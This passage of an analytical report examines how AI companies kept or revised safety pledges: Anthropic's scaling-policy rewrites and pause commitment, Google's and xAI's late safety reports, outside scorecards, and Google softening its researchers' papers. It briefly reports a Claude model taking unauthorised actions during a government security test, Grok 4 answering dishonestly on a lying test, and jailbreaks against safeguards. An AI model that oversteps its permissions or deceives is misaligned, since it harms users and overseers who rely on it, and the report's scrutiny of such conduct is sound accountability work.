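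Karnofsky (2026) also wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had "always" flagged that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. That describes the October 2024 footnote well but is less accurate for the 2023 text, which allowed such a change only if a catastrophe was imminent.

### The safeguards Anthropic built, and a late change to one of them

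Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. To meet the standard, it had developed classifiers, separate models that read what users type and what Claude answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that the policy had pushed it to build them. The claim is plausible, since classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers. Anthropic also activated ASL-3 without being sure it had to. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they would help an amateur build a weapon, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

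On 14 May 2025, days before activating the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in version 2.2 of the policy. The standard had required protecting model weights from theft by all but a few kinds of attacker. The exceptions included "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exceptions to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its policy page, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

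Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat that ASL-3 addresses would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft of the model's weights, and few employees could steal them anyway. The other danger at this level, that a model would sabotage Anthropic's research from within, doesn't depend on theft.

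Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had weakened its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online and give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The argument might still be right, but a company that couldn't meet its own standard in time would have had every reason to make the same argument in the same week. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by making the change a year earlier, or by having an outside reviewer confirm that it already met the old standard.

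### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall behind | Pause, unless the exception applied | No general promise to pause |
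| Chemical and biological misuse by people with basic training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Protecting weights from theft by hostile states | ASL-4, promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| A model that can double the pace of AI progress | Stronger security, largely undefined | Security research, fuller monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments |
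| Overall risk | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Standards to meet at each level | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |

The rewritten policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must at least match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

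The new risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, where customers would never see a problem. An outside organisation must review a report if it covers a model above that same threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This doesn't require Anthropic to do anything, but it responds to readers who thought the company had ruled out pausing. Version 3.2 made a small but real transfer of power by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, demand an outside review and approve the reviewers.

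Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it significantly helped an expert-backed team. To cross it now, a model has to replace scarce specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit, which is a higher bar. But Anthropic now also counts weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, not only those that could do far more.

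In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports. It also stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. But it had presented staff with access to the complete reports as a check, since they could object if the public version hid too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

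### The case for withdrawing the pause

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if only the careful ones stop, the careless ones will set the pace of development. The careful developers would also lose influence over the others and the ability to study the most advanced models.

The strength of this argument depends on how much Anthropic's absence would raise the risk from other companies, which nobody has measured. Suppose four companies, including Anthropic, each add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stopped, its 3 points would disappear, so the pause would make the world more dangerous only if it raised the risk from the other three by more than 3 points in total, or an average of more than 1 point each. If Anthropic is unusually careful and adds only 1 point, an average rise of just over a third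 of a point each would be enough.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the company improves its competitors' safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, after which those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. The spread of the policy is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required something like them by law. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In response, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the safety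 standard it is racing towards is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic's presence could raise the risk from the other companies, and the argument for carrying on fails.

The argument is also much weaker against a short pause than a long one, because a company that stops for two months to finish its safeguards doesn't let its competitors determine how AI develops.

A further argument for the change is that a costly threshold tempts a company to deny having reached it. If declaring a model dangerous would halt the business, the people who run the tests will be under pressure to find that it isn't. Anthropic's own record points both ways. With ASL-3 it accepted the cost of safeguards while still unsure that its models required them. But on 10 February 2026 it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for an entry-level researcher, while admitting that this was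 getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. (It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covered some of the same ground as the written case it would have owed.)

Anthropic adds that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which wrote that SL5, the top level in RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible". The quote supports Anthropic's claim less than it seems to, because the standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is SL4, one level lower.

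Anthropic's best argument may be that it announced the retreat openly and took the criticism. It could instead have kept the promise on paper and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, and few outsiders would have noticed.

### The critics, and a change of mind at GovAI

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people who acted on them. He also points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the promises.

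Commenters under Karnofsky's post were blunter. One argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that an honest version would have called the policy an internal document that promised nothing. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He said he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change beyond recognition, and that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had suggested escape clauses and relied on governments to turn the commitments into regulation. He thought the political will for such regulation had fallen well short of his hopes.

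If the critics are right, some of the harm fell on people who never worked at Anthropic. One commenter estimated that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved into plans built on if-then commitments, such as designing tests for the thresholds, at the expense of campaigning for direct limits on AI development. The figure is a guess, and others in the thread disputed the account. But one participant who had previously disagreed with the critic said the critic's view of these policies had "aged better than mine".

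A commenter also brought up financial interests, which the others had not mentioned. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and so, by marriage, did Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president. This doesn't refute anything Karnofsky wrote, but it is a reason to give more weight to people who reached similar conclusions without a financial stake.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a company that paused would alarm governments far more than one that published a report calling the risk unacceptable and carried on. They worried that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would copy the change without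 adopting the risk reports. And if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they argued, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

They became more positive after studying the details, because no existing safeguard had got weaker and Anthropic had promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor adopted, if it could do so at a similar cost. They also preferred the roadmap, which listed work that people could follow, to the old ASL-4, which had been an empty label. They had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, invoke its exception and play down the danger, or drop the promise and explain why, and they preferred the last. They still thought Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing for the roadmap or a board vote before releasing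 its most capable models.

Anthropic has made reasonably good progress on the roadmap since. By April, it had met the easy goal of starting its planned ambitious security projects and had finished an internal report on data retention. A harder goal, which it had only "moderate confidence" of meeting, was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test itself.

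### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic announced no pauses during the two and a half years when it was supposedly required to pause if necessary, but it has announced several since that period ended.

Around the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading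 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic probably gave up more through these delays than it ever did under the old pledge, which is evidence against the theory that it dropped the pledge because it would never slow down. The delays also slightly weaken Anthropic's defence, because it evidently could stop for six weeks without losing its place. But they differ from the pledge it withdrew because Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and nobody outside the company could have held it to any of this. It disclosed the six-week delay less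 than two weeks after its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

A disclosure in November also gave some idea of what the old promise might have required. In a November 10 filing for its share listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement of this. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. METR, which had reviewed the underlying report, had already thought it plausible that Anthropic met the threshold by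 July.

Earlier versions of the policy required ASL-4 security at roughly this level of ability. If they were still in force, Anthropic might have had to protect its weights against hostile states, pause, or invoke its exception, though it might also have argued that a forecast about future models didn't trigger these requirements. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause less than nine months before the promise could have applied. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to the security research, monitoring and assessments listed in the policy, along with outside review.

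### Washing, failure or correction

The safeguards are the best evidence against calling the policy safety-washing. Anthropic said in 2023 that more dangerous models would get stronger protection, and in 2025 it provided most of that protection, at some cost and before it was certain the rule applied. A company concerned only with its image could have declared its models below the threshold, and no outsider could have proved it wrong.

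The promise to pause deserves a harsher judgement. From 2023 it brought Anthropic recruits and goodwill among people worried about AI, and the company never had to pause. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's leaders never meant to do so, so the promise was a failed commitment rather than a proven deceit. Anthropic was honest when it withdrew the promise, but it should have corrected its description of the policy in October 2024, when it widened the exception in a footnote and still called the policy a commitment not to proceed. For the next 16 months, people relied on a promise that the company had already given itself a way out of.

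A promise that a company can revise binds it only while breaking the promise would hurt the company more than keeping it. For Anthropic, the harm from breaking this one was mostly embarrassment. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards because the embarrassment of failing to would have been worse than the work. It dropped the commitment to pause because stopping in the middle of a race would have hurt it far more than a few weeks of public criticism. A reader in 2023 could have predicted this by asking what Anthropic would lose by backing out of each commitment.

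A company that wants people to believe its promise to pause can make the promise harder to change. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic could instead give the trust a veto over any change that loosens the rules, and apply such changes only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change, so that it couldn't loosen the rules for a model it was about to release.

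## Safety reports late or missing: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4

In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety reports on their most powerful models. In 2025 Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, and xAI published its first on Grok 4 six weeks after release. Outsiders can check such a promise much more easily than a pledge of computing power or a promise to pause, because anyone can see whether a report was online when a model came out.

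### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, and publicly report what the systems could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

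In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report would cover the safety tests they had run, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They could leave out findings on dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They set no deadline for the reports and appointed nobody to check them.

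The July commitments also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model slightly weaker than a competitor's best without having to publish a report. OpenAI gave a similar reason in April 2025 for not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google could hardly make that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

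In May 2024 sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Anthropic was one of the sixteen, so when in 2026 it withdrew its own promise to pause, it also weakened its commitment to these governments. The text does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did.

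The companies promised to be open about how they carried all this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing their models. That second promise has no exception for secrets, and even a company that had involved no outsiders could easily keep it by saying so.

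### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" release

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for free on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google put out such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish the card at the full launch.

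TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to everyone who used Gemini free of charge, which meant hundreds of millions of people. The company said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Calling the model "experimental" would be a reasonable defence of a small trial, but a dangerous model would do just as much harm to those people under that label.

The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and had only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he offers two explanations. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and withheld the results until the full launch. The card had too little detail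 for readers to tell which was true. The first would mean that Google had released its best model without knowing how dangerous it was, while the second would mean only that it had failed to disclose its results.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". On 28 April it expanded the model card to 17 pages. Google concluded there that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. It added a longer technical report in late June.

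On 29 August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and name every outside tester, with test dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI said it chose Google because of its proximity (Google DeepMind is based in London), so the letter isn't evidence that Google was the worst offender.

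The complaint about lateness is weaker than it sounds. Companies promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they didn't say when they would publish the assessment, so PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of that promise.

PauseAI's other accusation is much stronger. Google refused to say whether any government had tested the model, even when Fortune asked directly. It waited until August, five months after the release, to tell TIME that it had shared the model with the British government's AI Security Institute and with outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

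Google also admitted that the institute had received the model only after 25 March, too late to influence the decision to release it. But Google told the press that its models undergo safety checks, including by the institute, "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That is true if development includes months of public use, but most readers would assume that the institute had tested the model before its release.

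### Grok 4 and six weeks without a report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. Around the same time, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. People then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to prevent this, and published the changes.

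Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether they showed a need for more safeguards. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts the omission with Musk's long record of warnings about AI. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor.

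Both men's employers could benefit from the criticism, and OpenAI's own record was poor. That February, it had released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the safety report, the same delay as Google's. But the critics' motives matter little here, because anyone could check that xAI hadn't published a system card for Grok 4.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI and was in a good position to know, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, though, the public could not tell whether the tests had found any.

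xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. (TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report, so the card may have gone online later than its date, or reporters may have missed it.) It contains some unflattering results. Grok 4 was dishonest on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test that puts a model in a situation where lying would help, asks separately what it believes, and counts contradictions. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the consumer version scored 71%, against 22% for human experts. xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" and said it had installed filters to block help with biological weapons.

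Marks had asked for this information. The six-week delay mattered because the public was using a model that outscored virologists without knowing whether it had any special safeguards. The card doesn't fully answer that question, because xAI tested the versions on sale in August and didn't say when it installed the filters, so a late report like this one may describe a safer product than the one people first used.

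The card also has gaps. xAI said that it hadn't tested for help with radiological or nuclear weapons, and explained that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. Readers can dispute that explanation, but they could more easily miss that xAI reported bias, dishonesty and flattery only for the version it sells to developers, and left out the consumer version. It did so even though it wrote that political bias mattered because Grok runs on Musk's social network, X, where it could influence public debate. It also didn't report any test for Grok's habit of consulting Musk's opinions.

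xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests, even when users tried to get round the safeguards. The one outside check is Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of models for business customers. It warns that in Microsoft's own tests, Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models Microsoft offers in the same way, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The two companies used different tests, so both may be right. Microsoft's warning is unusually credible because Microsoft was offering customers the model it criticised.

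### How outsiders score the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They gave a point only for adequate evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 76% of the scores, which is weaker agreement than it sounds because two people guessing at random would agree on about half.

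The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average is at most 20.8%.) They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies that produce neither received the points automatically.

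In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised a framework but had not published one. The researchers, working for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary detail, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

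The median score was 18%. These are low marks against a demanding standard, so the researchers also calculated what a company could score by copying the best existing provision on every criterion:

$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_{i=1}^{65} w_i \times \max_j s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is company $j$'s score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, with the weights summing to 1. Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 60% and 10% while another scored 20% and 50%. Each would average 35%, but the ceiling would be 55%, the average of the best scores on each criterion (60% and 50%). The real ceiling was 54%, three times the median. This helps rebut companies' claims that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already adopted each of them on paper.

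The outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, who considered much more than frameworks, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts".

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
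| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Ranked fourth |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Fail |

### What the scores can't detect

Google scored 77% on the White House scorecard, but less than three months after the cut-off date for evidence, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. None of the scorecard's 30 indicators measures timing, so a company that publishes a report three weeks late can earn the same points as one that publishes on time. Wang and colleagues, who did the scoring, acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

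The framework ratings have the same weakness, and Stelling and colleagues give Grok 4 as their example. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, then launched the model without a model card. Yet its framework earned the second-highest mark of the twelve for modelling risks, because it described concrete threats. A company could describe threats without acting on them, and xAI scored only 5% on treating risks, the lowest mark in that category. A draft of its framework had also included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025, by which time Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

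Different scorecards can also rank the same companies differently. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind on frameworks because it used firmer wording, but AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that also considers safety research and model cards, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so sceptics can check whether they were generous.

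The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which had answered the institute's survey. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, but these three may also have missed out on credit for work that the reviewers never saw. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, already had serious worries about advanced AI. Low grades are less surprising from such a panel than from neutral reviewers, though the ranking of the companies may still be sound.

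Disclosure can also hurt the company that discloses. Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated its August 2025 safety policy days after publishing it, by releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. The evidence came from xAI's own documents, and nobody could have caught the company this way if it had published neither a policy nor a model card. Anyone who counts violations should therefore also count how many promises and results each company has published.

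### Reading a company's reports in order

A reader can learn a good deal without a scorecard by noting when each report appeared.

| Model | Public release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | None planned |
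| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | The same day | None |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and Hendrycks said much the same of Grok 4. If so, either company could have published a table of results on launch day with little extra work. A long delay therefore suggests that the tests weren't finished, that the results were awkward, or that nobody senior cared. Publishing on time is much weaker evidence of genuine safety work, because a company with poor safeguards can do it too, and California law now requires such reports anyway.

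Google's timing has improved. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of the model's release, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider research partnership with the AI Security Institute, including joint publications and access to Google DeepMind's models. This partly addresses the parliamentarians' complaint about outside testing, though research access doesn't guarantee that the institute can test every model before its public release.

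xAI became more regular after Grok 4. It published cards for several models that autumn, a new safety framework on 31 December, and in April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), with tests for harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking. Then the company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Forkast noted that it came with no model card and no safety results. The card followed six days later. For the next model, the company revised SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) after five days, and listed the four tests whose results it had corrected. The errors suggest haste, but a company worried only about its image could have replaced the file without telling anyone.

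The content of the cards changed too. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, and about half of its 31 tests measure how well the model codes, searches or does office work. The company also replaced the MASK honesty test with a version called "MASK-Rectified", so readers can't directly compare the result with Grok 4's 43%, though they can compare the biology and chemistry results.

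| | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60–71% | 65.5% |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 87–88% | 90.9% |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 83–85% | 87.3% |
| The company's description of the model's biology | "area of highest concern" | "solid but sub-threshold" |

The virology scores aren't fully comparable, because xAI gave Grok 4 only the questions without images. Still, the scores had barely changed, while xAI sounded far less concerned about them. The newer card's biology section gave no figure for the threshold and left out the human experts' 22%, which xAI had printed beside Grok 4's results. The company may have decided, defensibly, that test scores exaggerate how much a model would help a trained biologist. But it should then have explained why similar scores had worried it eleven months earlier.

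## Unwelcome findings published and suppressed: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies decide which of their researchers' findings to publish. A company that cares only about its image has good reason to hold back evidence that its own product does harm. It has less reason to hide the failure of a research method, because few customers will hear of it. It may be glad to publish an alarming result that also advertises its product, as critics said the warnings about Claude Mythos did. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have between them published all three kinds of finding, and Google has also tried to stop or soften some.

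### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. She was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. The dispute was over a new paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, the kind of AI that later powered ChatGPT.

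A co-author, the linguist Emily Bender, gave a draft to reporters, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft's four main warnings about large language models. Training them takes a great deal of electricity. Their training data is too large for anyone to check for racist or abusive text. They draw money away from research on AI that might actually understand language. Their fluent output can fool people. The draft cited 128 other works, so little of this was secret, but the warnings applied to Google's own products because its search engine ran partly on such a model.

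Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. The criticisms were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, and Google wouldn't tell her who had written it.

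Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the researchers had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the review. He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review. Dean says the company accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her.

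The two accounts of the review conflict less than they seem to. The policy staff could have known about the project for two months and still have received the finished paper only a day before the deadline. In that case Google had a fair complaint about procedure. But that doesn't explain why Google ordered a retraction instead of asking for more references, particularly as the conference's reviewers had yet to examine the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft did mention some efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it argued that they fell short.

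The order did not suppress the paper. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, the paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it famous.

### Softer words in published papers

Outsiders can more easily miss a softened paper than a blocked one, because they see only the final text. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprinted Reuters investigation, found that Google had introduced a review that year requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively.

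One of these papers was about systems that recommend videos and articles. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, discriminate and increase political polarisation. The published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The researchers also removed all of the draft's references to Google products, including YouTube.

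Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Getting it published took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. In February 2021, one of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues calling the edits by Google's lawyers "deeply insidious", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. The edits changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and the researchers had to delete references to Google's technology.

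Some facts count in Google's favor. Most employers check research for trade secrets and legal risks, and the paper on leaked training data still reported its main finding. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, so three softened papers would be a small share. But Reuters knew about those three only because employees talked to reporters and read internal messages to them, so the true number could be much higher. The edits also removed the information readers most needed, which was how serious the researchers thought the problem was and whose products had it.

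In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure. It declined to disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Around the same time Google fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, who had told Reuters that the company was getting into "a serious problem of censorship". Google said she had broken its rules by moving files outside the company. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior colleague to clarify it.

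Google later wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had made its research reviews more consistent and transparent after "a prominent researcher left". Nobody outside the company could check this, because Google published neither the inquiry's findings nor a list of the papers it had changed or stopped.

### A failed method at Google DeepMind

The complaints returned in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The main changes reported were a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns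 Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

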